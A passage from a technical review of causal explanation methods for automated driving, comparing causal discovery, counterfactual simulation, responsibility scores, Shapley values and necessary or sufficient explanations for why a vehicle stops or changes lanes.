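Removing one object at a time also misses redundant causes, such as the red light and the braking lead car at the junction. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for a scene with two red signals and a pedestrian on the crossing.

Lusvarghi and colleagues instead start from an empty road and add one object at a time. If the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left while two cars approach, either car alone is enough to make it stop, so both count as relevant. This method has the opposite blind spot, because an object that matters only in combination with another scores zero. For example, a parked car might force the ego vehicle over the centre line, so that it has to wait for an oncoming car. On an otherwise empty road, the oncoming car would pass in its own lane and the ego vehicle's plan would not change.

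## Can a causal graph built from driving records separate cause from context?

Deleting an object and replanning works only if the tester can rerun the driving model. Nobody can rerun a human driver, and an accident investigator may have only the log of a vehicle with closed software. The backdoor formula may still allow an adjustment for context, but it requires a causal graph. Experts can draw the graph from their knowledge of traffic, or a causal discovery algorithm can estimate it from the records.

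### How discovery algorithms choose a graph

Some algorithms test for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if neither helps predict the other among cases where the third has the same value. Suppose the records of the junction include the pedestrian, whose presence is linked only to the light and affects nobody's driving. The ego vehicle brakes more often when a pedestrian is waiting, so the algorithm starts with a link between the two. It then compares approaches to the junction under the same light, finds that the pedestrian makes no difference, and deletes the link. In this case, the records alone show that the pedestrian is not a direct cause.

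The directions of the arrows are harder to find. The light, the lead car and the ego vehicle stay linked to one another under every test, and all six possible causal orders of the three fit the table of frequencies equally well, including one in which the ego vehicle's braking turns the light red. The records also don't show whether the pedestrian pressed the button that changed the light or came to the kerb because it had changed. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) says that discovery algorithms are inherently unable to choose between graphs in the same class.

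Other algorithms score whole graphs. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion,

log L − (k/2) log n

where L is the likelihood of the records under the graph, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of records. An extra arrow improves the score only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, so many programs change one arrow at a time and keep the changes that help. In its usual forms, this score is the same for every graph in an equivalence class, so it doesn't settle the directions either. A method named LiNGAM can settle them, but only by assuming that every effect is linear and that the random variation does not follow a normal distribution.

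Most discovery algorithms also assume that the records include every common cause. If the log omits the light, the pedestrian's presence remains associated with the ego vehicle's braking, whether or not the lead car brakes. When the lead car brakes, the ego vehicle brakes on 89% of approaches with a pedestrian and 80% of those without. When the lead car doesn't brake, the figures are 36% and 15%. An algorithm that makes this assumption will therefore wrongly treat the pedestrian as a cause or an effect of the braking. Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes but leave more arrows undecided.

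A further assumption, called faithfulness, is that effects do not cancel out. This assumption often fails in traffic because drivers compensate for what others do. When the lead car slows down, the gap behind it shrinks, but the following driver also slows down, which widens the gap again. If the driver compensates perfectly, the gap stays constant and the records show no relation between the gap and the lead car's speed, even though that speed strongly affects the gap.

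### Testing discovery on real traffic

In an Oxford thesis, *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, Howard (2025) tested ten causal discovery algorithms on drone recordings of German motorways (the highD dataset), a second dataset named Woven, and artificial scenes. The algorithms had to use vehicles' speeds or accelerations to work out which vehicles influenced which. Howard then developed a simulation method, SimCARS, which outperformed them. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) conclude from tests on real vehicle data that many causal discovery methods are unsuitable for robotics.

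The task is difficult partly because real links are rare. The highD scenes in the 2025 paper contain two vehicles close together in one lane and several unrelated ones. A scene with six vehicles has 15 pairs but only one real link. An algorithm that always finds this link but also wrongly connects 10% of the other pairs will produce an average of 2.4 links, 1.4 of them false. Unrelated vehicles may also slow down together for a speed limit or a bend, and this common cause is hidden if the records contain only the vehicles' motion.

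### Simulating what a driver would otherwise have done

SimCARS treats each driver as someone who chooses between actions, and asks whether the choice would have been different if another driver had acted differently. Suppose car C brakes and car A, behind it, slows down. The version in the 2025 paper has four steps:

1. It simulates a range of actions that A could have taken. It scores each outcome on five measures, which cover lane changes, the gap to the vehicle ahead, high speed, low speed and outside forces such as collisions.
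2. It looks for weights on these measures that give the highest reward to the outcomes closest to what A really did. These weights are A's reward profile.
3. It uses this profile to plan for A twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a simulated scene where C continued its previous action.
4. If the two plans differ by more than a set threshold, it concludes that C's action caused A's.

The reward for an outcome o is a weighted sum,

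r(o) = γ₀r₀(o) + γ₁r₁(o) + … + γ₄r₄(o) + γ₅

For example, the gap measure reaches its maximum at a gap of two seconds' driving and falls proportionally for shorter gaps. The method fits the weights γ by linear regression, giving each simulated outcome a target reward of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the real outcome. The weights also add a motive to the explanation, such as that A slowed down because C braked and A valued a safe gap.

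This approach addresses a passenger's question about a single stop and doesn't need many similar cases. But its simulator must contain all the relevant causes. The simulator in the 2025 paper models vehicles, their controls and their collisions, but not traffic lights. At the junction, the method would probably find that A would have kept going if C had not braked, and attribute the whole stop to C. The reward profile has a similar weakness. The method infers A's motives from the action it is trying to explain, so a driver who slowed down for the light would seem to care a great deal about the gap.

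The evaluation doesn't resolve these doubts. Howard and colleagues used 115 highD scenes and assumed that the two vehicles in the same lane influenced each other and the others did not. They counted a link as correct whatever its direction, so a method that attributed the front car's braking to the car behind would score as well as one that got the direction right. A single link between any of the two vehicles' actions was also enough, so the score doesn't show whether the method explained a particular action correctly. According to Howard's thesis, the version with reward profiles is about as accurate as the original SimCARS, and its advantage is that its explanations can express more.

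### Learning a graph of lane changes

Manzour and colleagues combined causal discovery with expert knowledge. They used highD recordings of about 110,000 vehicles and described each moment with 47 variables, whose values were words such as "close", "much faster" or "congested". The outcome was whether the vehicle would move left, move right or stay in its lane.

Before running the algorithm, DECI, the researchers listed the arrows it was not allowed to draw. Rush hour could affect traffic density, but not the reverse. Time to collision could not affect the gap or the relative speed, because it is calculated from them. The future manoeuvre could not affect anything. These rules fixed many directions that cannot be inferred from the records. DECI then learned the remaining arrows and the strength of each dependence together. In the resulting graph, rush hour affects density, which influences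 the manoeuvre both directly and through gaps and speeds. The graph is physically plausible, but this is weak evidence that it is correct, because the researchers had already ruled out many of the implausible alternatives.

They used the graph to estimate how setting one variable to a new value would change the probability of a lane change in either direction. The last three columns of the table give the results of checks on each estimate.

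| Change | Estimated effect | With a random variable as the cause | With a random common cause added | On 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed, from centred to moving right | 0.498 | −0.001 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| Time to collision with the car ahead, from "diverging fast" to "critical" | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| Speed relative to the car ahead, from similar to much faster | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.370 |

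The largest effect is probably not what a passenger would call a cause, because a driver who is already drifting to the right has usually decided to change lanes and begun the manoeuvre. When Manzour and colleagues trained another model on the period before any sideways motion began, the effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell from 0.4–0.6 to 0.07–0.09. Removing both variables lowered that model's F1 score only from 78.5% to 78.1% in the last second of that period. The original model had scored 96.3% in the last second before the vehicle reached the lane marking, so some of its accuracy probably came from data recorded after the manoeuvre had begun.

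Time to collision is a more plausible cause, but the estimate compares two extremes. "Diverging fast" means the car ahead is pulling away, and "critical" means the two cars would collide within about four seconds at their current speeds. Changing one state into the other requires a change in relative speed. In the graph, relative speed can also influence the manoeuvre directly, so isolating the effect of time to collision requires holding relative speed fixed. But at a fixed relative speed, the records will hardly ever include both states. The estimate must therefore rest on extrapolation, or on a comparison in which relative speed changes too. It is safer to read 0.451 as the effect of closing in quickly on the car ahead instead of falling behind it.

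The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers selected the data. They used equal numbers of left changes, right changes and moments without a change, so two thirds of their samples preceded a lane change. Suppose a factor raises the probability of a lane change from 40% to 85% in these data. On a road where only 2% of moments precede a lane change, it would raise the probability from 0.7% to 5.5%. The factor would still matter, but telling a passenger that it added 45 percentage points would be badly misleading.

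To explain a single prediction, the method follows the arrows backwards. In an example with made-up numbers, the average probability of a left lane change is 0.24, and setting the time to collision to "critical" raises it to 0.43. Setting the relative speed to "much faster" raises the probability of a critical time to collision from 0.18 to 0.62. The explanation is that the speed difference led to a critical time to collision, which led to the lane change. This is more informative than an importance score because it places the upstream cause before the mediator. However, each step uses an average over all the traffic in the data, so it doesn't show that this driver would have stayed in the lane if the car ahead had been faster.

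### What refutation tests can miss

The checks in the table are known as refutation tests, and all three estimates passed them. If a random variable replaces the cause and still seems to have an effect, something is wrong with the analysis. Adding a random common cause or dropping a fifth of the data should leave the estimate almost unchanged.

A variable that has no effect on braking can also pass all three tests. Suppose again that the log of the junction omits the light, and a waiting pedestrian seems to raise the probability of braking by 0.36 but actually has no effect. If an analyst replaces the pedestrian with a random variable, the estimated effect disappears, as it should. If the analyst adjusts for an extra random variable, the estimate stays at 0.36, because a variable unrelated to the light can't remove the confounding that the light causes. If the analyst uses only 80% of the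 approaches, the estimate stays at about 0.36, because the light confounds those too.

Refutation tests are better at finding programming errors and estimates that depend on a few unusual records. Even for these problems, dropping a random fifth of the data is a mild test of the lane-change study, because its samples are individual frames. If several frames come from the same manoeuvre, the remaining 80% will still cover nearly all the manoeuvres. Leaving out whole motorways would show more clearly whether the effect holds on other motorways.

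### When is a causal model good enough?

Koopmann and colleagues address this question for criticality, which is roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. Their method starts with a factor that tends to accompany high risk, such as heavy rain. The analyst draws a graph of how the factor arises and how it affects a measure of risk, φ. The analyst then checks the graph against data before using it to design a safety rule, such as not operating the vehicle in heavy precipitation below freezing.

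Two of their quantities describe the importance of a factor:

average causal effect = E(φ | do(factor present)) − E(φ | do(factor absent))

extent of explanation = 1 − E(φ | do(factor absent)) / E(φ)

In an invented example, φ is 1 if the braking distance is long and 0 if it is short. Heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6, so its average causal effect is 0.2 and the ratio of the two expected values is 1.5. The extent of explanation is 0.14, so preventing heavy rain would eliminate 14% of long braking distances. A factor can therefore have a large effect when present but account for little of the total risk.

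The accuracy of both quantities depends on the graph. Koopmann and colleagues tested ways of checking the graph by inventing a "reality" and a model by an imaginary expert who was wrong about the causes of rain. The simplest check, which compares how often heavy rain occurs in the model and in reality, gave a difference of zero, so the wrong model passed. A check that also compared how rain depends on other variables gave 0.0141, and one that compared the strength of causal influences gave 0.0181, so both detected a discrepancy.

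The check on dependences still can't distinguish between graphs that fit the data equally well, such as the six at the junction. The check on causal influences is meant to solve this, but calculating those influences from real data already requires a causal graph. If the analyst uses the same wrong arrow for the real data and for the model, the two results may agree. Koopmann and colleagues describe the checks as guidance for experts and set no threshold for passing them. They leave it to future research to develop statistical tests that would turn the checks into a decision rule.

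A realistic graph can require a lot of data. In the paper's main example, estimating how a slippery road affects risk requires adjusting for nine variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure, wheel slip and the planned steering. Most of these measurements have to come from inside the vehicle, so drone recordings such as highD can't provide them.

### A study of testing, cited as evidence about explanations

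Zadeh and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Giamattei and colleagues to support their statement that current models struggle to isolate the dominant cause from confounding context. But that paper measures how well a causal graph helps engineers find failures in a driving system, and doesn't test any explanation model.

Giamattei and colleagues tested Pylot, an open driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each test had 16 inputs, such as road type, weather, target speed and the presence of other vehicles, and took about nine minutes. Their method, CART, learns a graph from earlier tests and uses it to predict what would happen if one input changed. It then runs only the most promising tests. They counted violations of six requirements, including avoiding collisions, staying near the centre of the lane and reaching the destination in time.

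With 100 earlier tests to learn from, CART found an average of 13.65 violations in a two-hour session. SAMOTA, a rival method that predicts results with ordinary machine learning, found 8.80 with a starting set of the same size, and random testing found 5.25. With 39 earlier tests, CART found 10.95 and SAMOTA 9.45, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than half of the violations that CART found with 100 earlier tests were failures to travel far enough in the time allowed, and none involved a pedestrian. *Causality-aware safety testing* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates a causal method by the variety of violations it finds and how efficiently it finds them.

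The paper discusses confounding using the example of road type, which can affect both a vehicle's target speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The example supports the general concern about context, but it does not show that explanation models fail to deal with it. The experiments also avoid much of the difficulty of real driving records, because a tester in a simulator can vary road type and speed independently.

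Giamattei and colleagues compared five causal discovery algorithms and found that all five predicted test results with an error between 5% and 6%, with no significant difference between them. Discovery algorithms can produce different graphs from the same data, so accurate predictions don't show that a particular graph is correct. The researchers also found that the graph stayed the same when they increased the starting set from 100 to 150 tests, and concluded that it was close to the true one. But a stable graph can still be wrong, because more data of the same kind will not correct a false assumption.

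### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden common cause can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the lane-change study, suppose that an unrecorded factor raises the probability of a lane change by g, whatever the time to collision. Let p₁ be the share of cases with a critical time to collision in which the factor is present, and p₀ its share among otherwise similar cases in which the car ahead is pulling away. Then

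estimated effect = true effect + g × (p₁ − p₀)

For the true effect to be zero, the last term would have to equal the whole estimate of 0.451.

| The hidden factor raises the probability of a lane change by | It would have to be more common in critical cases by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 percentage points |
| 0.6 | 75 percentage points |
| 0.7 | 64 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 50 percentage points |

A hidden factor that raised the probability by less than 0.451 could not explain the whole estimate, however unevenly it occurred. For comparison, the red light at the junction added 0.34 to the apparent effect of the lead car (0.66 instead of 0.32). To explain the whole estimate, a hidden factor would have to be about a third stronger than the red light, which is unlikely for weather or road surface.

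The driver's intention might explain the estimated effect. A driver who plans to overtake may speed up towards the car ahead and then change lanes, so the plan causes both the critical time to collision and the lane change. If such a plan raised the probability of a lane change by 0.9, and was present in 80% of critical cases and 30% of the others, it would account for 0.45, or nearly all of the estimate. The plan would be a confounder only if the driver had formed it for a reason unrelated to the car ahead, such as being in a hurry. If the slow car ahead prompted the plan, the plan is a mediator, and its contribution is part of the true effect.

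A much weaker factor could change which cause ranks first. The estimate for time to collision exceeds the one for relative speed by only 0.072. A hidden factor that raised the probability of a lane change by 0.3 and was 25 percentage points more common in critical cases would add 0.075 to the estimate for time to collision. If the factor did not also inflate the estimate for relative speed, correcting for it would put relative speed ahead.

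## When several causes act at once, which one is dominant?

Suppose that an analyst has no hidden factors to worry about, knows exactly how a planner works and can rerun it on any version of a scene. The ego vehicle approaches a red light, and a car has already stopped in front of it. The planner's rule is

Y = Z or S

where Y means that the ego vehicle stops, Z that the light is red and S that the car ahead has stopped. As with the redundant causes described earlier, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero, although nothing else in the scene gave the planner a reason to stop. More data wouldn't help, because the analyst already knows everything about the planner. What is missing is a definition of "main cause".

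Measures designed for traffic can run into the same problem. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures how far one road user restricts another. V is the range of accelerations that the affected road user could choose without a collision, and V* is the range it would have had if the other road user had made its normally expected move. The score is essentially (V* − V)/V*, so it is 1 if the other road user leaves no safe option. Suppose two cars block the same lane. If either had moved as expected, the other would still block the lane, so V* equals V and both cars score zero. The score also depends on which move the analyst expects. If the analyst expects cars to stop at red lights, a car that does so scores zero by definition, however completely it blocks the vehicle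 behind.

### Causes that matter only if something else changes

The theory of actual causation, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed, deals with overdetermination by allowing a second change. A factor can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it in some altered version of the situation, called a contingency. As Chockler and Halpern set out in *Responsibility and Blame*, a factor is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

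1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. Under some contingency, removing the factor removes the outcome. With the factor in place, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if the variables that link the two return to their actual values.
3. The factor includes nothing superfluous.

For the red light, the contingency is that the car ahead is absent. The vehicle would then stop if the light were red and drive on if it were green, so the red light was a cause of the real stop. The stopped car was also a cause, because under the contingency that the light is green, the vehicle would stop only if the car were there. A pedestrian whom the planner ignores is not a cause, because no change to the rest of the scene would make the stop depend on the pedestrian.

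Chockler and Halpern turn this yes-or-no definition into a score, the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A factor's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor makes a difference. The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes, each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before one more switch mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At the junction, k is 1 for both the light and the stopped car, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If someone were also crossing the road, and that alone was enough to stop the vehicle, all three would have a responsibility of 1/3.

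Real causes no longer score zero, but the score doesn't identify the dominant one because it measures how many backups each cause had. The red light would have stopped the vehicle on its own, so a responsibility of 1/3 doesn't make it a weak reason to stop. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to measure fault tolerance, where a low score is good because it means the system doesn't depend on any single component.

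Lawyers have a similar test, called NESS, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares with the structural definition. A factor passes if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The light and the stopped car both pass, and the test doesn't rank them.

### When one cause gets there first

Sometimes two events could each have produced an outcome, but only one of them did. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

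The equivalent in a vehicle might involve two pieces of software. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard some way before a red light, and an emergency braking system stops the ego vehicle. The planner would have stopped for the light, but the vehicle had already stopped. A model that contains only the light, the lead car and the stop can't represent the fact that only the emergency system braked, so it gives the light and the lead car a responsibility of 1/2 each. A more detailed model adds variables for whether the emergency system braked and whether the planner braked for the light. If the analyst removes the lead car while holding fixed the fact that the planner did not brake, the vehicle doesn't stop. The lead car therefore has a responsibility of 1, and the light has none.

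That result depends on a strange contingency, in which the lead car is absent, the light is red and the planner still doesn't brake. Chockler and Halpern describe a version of the definition that rules out such unreasonable combinations. Under that version, the lead car's responsibility falls back to 1/2, although the light still doesn't count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that something can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. Engineers need a record of which component issued the braking command and when, because editing the scene alone can't distinguish pre-emption from two causes acting together.

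An investigator who doesn't know which situation applies can average over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, and the same calculation works for the 288 stops in the earlier numerical example, where the light was red and the lead car braked. In the earlier split with the fewest possible overdetermined stops, 128 stops depended on the light, 64 on the lead car and 96 on neither alone. Of those 96, 32 would have happened even with both absent, so neither was a cause. In the other 64, the light and the lead car each had a responsibility of 1/2.

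Light: (128 + 64 × ½)/288 = 0.56

Lead car: (64 + 64 × ½)/288 = 0.33

The light ranks first on average, but this ranking can be wrong for a particular stop, as it was for the 64 stops that depended on the lead car alone.

### How different measures rank the same causes

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of causes even when every fact is known. Suppose a planner stops the vehicle if the light is red, or if the car ahead has stopped and the gap to it is short. An engineer tests the planner on a simulated busy street where these three conditions vary independently. The light is red in 20% of the tests, the car ahead has stopped in 80%, and the gap is short in 90%. In the scene to be explained, all three conditions hold.

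Two of the measures in the comparison are probabilities that answer opposite questions. The probability of necessity covers cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, and asks how often the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency covers cases where neither occurred, and asks how often introducing the cause would have produced the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) writes the second as

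PS = P(Y_c = y | C = c′, Y ≠ y)

where Y_c is the value that Y would take if the cause C were set to c, and c′ is the alternative value of C. The probability of necessity is the mirror image:

PN = P(Y_c′ ≠ y | C = c, Y = y)

| Measure | Red light | Car ahead has stopped | Gap is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect over all tests | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
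| Probability of sufficiency | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Effect of removing it from this scene | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility in this scene | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share in this scene | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The red light ranks last by average effect and by necessity, because on this street the vehicle would usually have stopped for the queue anyway. It ranks first by sufficiency, because a red light always stops the vehicle, while a stopped car does so only if the gap is short. Here the average effect equals the probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient, because none of the three factors ever prevents a stop.

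On a quieter road, where the car ahead has stopped in only 10% of the tests, the light would have the larger average effect, even though the planner and the scene would be the same. The light's effect would rise to 0.91, while the stopped car's would stay at 0.72.

The last two rows both describe the single scene, but they treat combinations of factors differently. The vehicle drives on if the engineer removes the light and the stopped car together, or the light and the short gap together. All three factors have the same responsibility because each needs one other change before removing it makes the vehicle drive on. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that this score does not reflect how many such combinations a factor belongs to. The light belongs to two, and the other factors to one each. The Shapley value takes this into account. If the three factors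 are added one at a time, there are six possible orders. Adding the light is what makes the vehicle stop in four of them, and adding each of the others does so in one.

But the Shapley shares depend on how the analyst divides up the scene. If "a stopped car close ahead" counts as one factor instead of two, it and the light each get 1/2. The planner's rule is the same, but there is no longer a dominant factor. Anyone who ranks causes by Shapley values therefore has to justify both the list of factors and the baseline.

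### Reproducing a failure or preventing it

The choice between measures can depend on what the explanation is for. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* distinguishes engineers who want to reproduce a failure from engineers who want to prevent it. Sufficient explanations, the minimal crash-causing sets described earlier, are for reproducing a failure. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) had already applied them to software-controlled machines. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations* adds the necessary explanation, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

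At the junction, the red light and the stopped car are each a sufficient explanation. The only necessary explanation contains both, so removing just one would not make the vehicle drive on. In the paper's example with more obstacles, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause a crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does, even though those two could not have caused it by themselves.

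Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 19 obstacles have more than 500,000 subsets. The paper's search for a necessary explanation uses responsibility as a guide:

1. Remove a random selection of obstacles, rerun the simulation and repeat this 50 times.
2. Keep the removals that changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller successful removal.
3. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it.
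4. Starting with the full scene, remove obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes.
5. Search the removed obstacles for a smaller set that is still enough.

Poor scores can slow this search, but it will still find an explanation as long as an empty track would prevent the crash, because in the worst case step 4 removes every obstacle. The set it finds contains no unnecessary obstacles, but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the scene.

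The researchers tested the search on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They did not let it remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would have been a trivial answer. They compared it with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles, then pairs, and so on. The table averages the results over all track types and numbers of obstacles.

| Simulator | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search | Saving |
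|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer | 619 | 367 | 41% |
| MetaDrive | 795 | 647 | 19% |

The saving varied from 5% to 78% between settings. The guided search was faster in every setting, even counting the 50 runs needed to estimate the scores. But the exhaustive search always finds the smallest possible set, so part of the saving may come from the guided search accepting larger ones. The number of runs doesn't show how often this happened.

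A changed outcome can also still be a crash. The researchers classify crashes by the obstacle the car hits and count the outcome as changed if the car no longer fails in the same way. Removing two obstacles could therefore qualify as a necessary explanation even if the car then hit a third. An engineer who wants to prevent crashes altogether should require a successful drive instead.

The researchers also used necessary explanations to find small changes that would avoid a crash, with a limit of 400 runs per scene. In LiteRacer, their method and random changes both succeeded every time, but their method needed smaller changes, such as an average distance of 0.42 instead of 1.03 on one narrow track with 19 obstacles. In the more difficult MetaDrive scenes, it also had the highest success rate. These results are good evidence that the sets contain obstacles worth changing. They don't identify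 a dominant obstacle, because the method uses responsibility only to decide where to look first, and every member of a smallest set has the same responsibility score.

### Ranking causes across simulated futures

Another approach is to look for whatever tracks the action as the scene unfolds in different ways. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, call their version CEMA. They applied it to IGP2, a planner that predicts where other vehicles are going and searches for a good route among them. To explain a lane change, CEMA does the following:

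1. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 possible futures, in which the other vehicles have different goals and take different paths.
3. It records whether the ego vehicle changed lanes in each future, and what the other vehicles did.
4. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviour, and ranks each behaviour by its weight.

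CEMA also explains actions by their purpose. In one scenario, a car cut in front of the ego vehicle and slowed down, and the ego vehicle changed lanes. CEMA compares the futures with and without the lane change on measures such as journey time and collisions, and ranks the measures by how much they differ. CEMA's results showed that changing lanes mainly saved time, and that the other car's low speed and braking were the main external causes.

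CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in all four test scenarios. The top causes stayed the same when Gyevnar and colleagues extended one scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave the regression 180 features. The ranking was also correct with few simulated futures, and it changed little when the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour became more random. These results are encouraging for a method that doesn't need a causal graph. However, four scenarios are a small test, and the expert explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2. In a survey of 200 people, CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as explanations written by other people, but these ratings don't show whether an explanation is correct.

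CEMA avoids the zeros that result from removing one cause at a time. If the light and the car ahead both vary between futures, both will be associated with stopping. Their ranking can depend on how often each one requires a stop. Suppose the light stays red in 90% of the futures and the car ahead stays stopped in 50%, independently of each other, and either is enough to stop the ego vehicle. The correlation with stopping is then 0.69 for the light and 0.23 for the car. Swapping the percentages would swap the ranking. CEMA's regression weights needn't equal these correlations, but its tests don't show whether its ranking would also depend on frequency, because they covered lane changes and decisions to enter a road or a roundabout, not stops with two sufficient causes.

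A cause that never varies is even harder to identify. If the light stays red in all 100 futures, the vehicle stops in all of them, and the regression can't estimate the light's effect. The version that Gyevnar and colleagues tested couldn't have identified the light even if it had varied, since its features describe only how vehicles move. Those features also overlap. A car that is about to turn right will be slower, decelerating and turning, so the regression has to split the effect of one manoeuvre among several features. If a bystander's behaviour correlates with the real cause in the simulated futures, as it does on the road, the regression may also attribute some of the effect to the bystander.

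### Causes inside the planner's calculation

A planner's goals are also causes of its actions, along with the things on the road discussed so far. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a vehicle that has stopped behind a truck. The vehicle may be waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass or dealing with a technical fault. The truck is present in all three cases, so naming it as the cause doesn't tell the passenger much.

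The method of Nashed and colleagues applies to planners that use a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each result. The planner chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nashed and colleagues draw a causal graph of this calculation, not of the traffic, so they can look for four kinds of cause: features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states.

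To rank the causes, Nashed and colleagues extend the degree of responsibility. The original score suits features with two values, such as red or not red, but *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that it makes sense to extend it to features with more. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) addresses the related problem of continuous inputs, such as speed and distance. Nashed and colleagues' method, MeanRESP, tries every value a feature could take and measures how many would change the action. If it has to change β other features first, it divides the result by 1 + β.

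The full 2022 version of their paper demonstrates this with a simulated robot that can move towards several goals or stop for repairs. In one scenario, the robot turns left mainly because it has little time left before it breaks down. This cause scores 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the robot's position and 0.60 for the absence of a repair station. In another scenario, the robot plans to have itself repaired over and over instead of heading for the most valuable goal, because repairs earn it a small positive reward. The analysis of rewards exposes this design fault, which a description of the scene alone would not have revealed.

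The scores depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. In the scenarios about rewards, the researchers let each reward vary between −100 and 100. One goal's reward was already 100 and could not rise, which is partly why the method found that it was not a cause. A wider range might have given a different answer. An engineer studying an automated vehicle would have to choose a range for distance in the same way. Considering gaps of up to 50 metres rather than up to 200 could change whether the gap to the car ahead ranks above the colour of the light.

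Nashed and colleagues also showed 189 people clips of simulated motorway driving with seven explanations of each action. For each kind of cause the researchers could compare, people preferred the causal method's explanation to one from an older rule of thumb. This preference doesn't show that the method identified the dominant cause. The method also needs a planner with explicit states and rewards, which a neural network trained on recordings doesn't have.

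### The red light or the stopped car?

Some systems choose a single cause, and their choice depends heavily on the rule they use. *Automatic Cause Determination in Road Scene Understanding* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the vehicle stops with a stationary object and a pedestrian on the road ahead. The paper's program, CAIDLOGIC, labels the object "true" as a cause and the pedestrian "both true and false", which Belmecheri and colleagues take to mean that the pedestrian was not the main cause.

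CAIDLOGIC checks the few video frames before a stop for fixed patterns, such as a pedestrian in the road, and combines the results using a four-valued logic (true, false, both and neither). It labels a cause "both" when the frames give conflicting results. A pedestrian who steps into the road halfway through the frames could therefore be labelled "both" despite being the reason for the stop, so the label doesn't measure how much the pedestrian contributed. The test covered ten scenes, and the researchers had to judge the correct causes themselves because no labelled data existed.

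The example closest to the junction comes from Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*. They recorded a driving instructor describing his observations and plans aloud while driving through London. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the vehicle's action from the traffic light, the most important road user in each lane and the vehicle's next planned move. The model was right 75% of the time on test data, and more often on stops.

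To explain a prediction, the system gives each input a SHAP score. It names the input with the highest score, along with any others whose scores are within 50% of it. In one scene, the automated vehicle was stopping behind a stationary vehicle at a red light. The system named only the light: "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". But when it stated what would have to be different for the vehicle to move, it listed both a green light and a free lane ahead.

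The two statements are consistent. The first gives one sufficient cause, and the second gives the full set of changes needed to get the vehicle moving. If either cause was enough to keep the vehicle stopped, the light ranks no higher than the other cause on measures based only on this scene. Removing only one of them leaves the vehicle stopped, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

There is still a good argument for choosing the light. It had probably stopped the vehicle in front as well, so it was both a direct cause and the source of the other cause. In the earlier numerical example, the light also had a much larger total average effect than the lead car. The system instead relied on SHAP scores, which can change with retraining, and a cut-off with no causal meaning. It would include the stationary vehicle at 51% of the light's score but not at 49%. The researchers had also narrowed the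 choice in advance by recording only one road user per lane when several were present.

No one can check the choice of dominant cause against what the driver relied on, because the instructor was driving. If a planner had been in control, an engineer could have tested the four combinations of light and lead vehicle and used the log to see which one triggered the braking.

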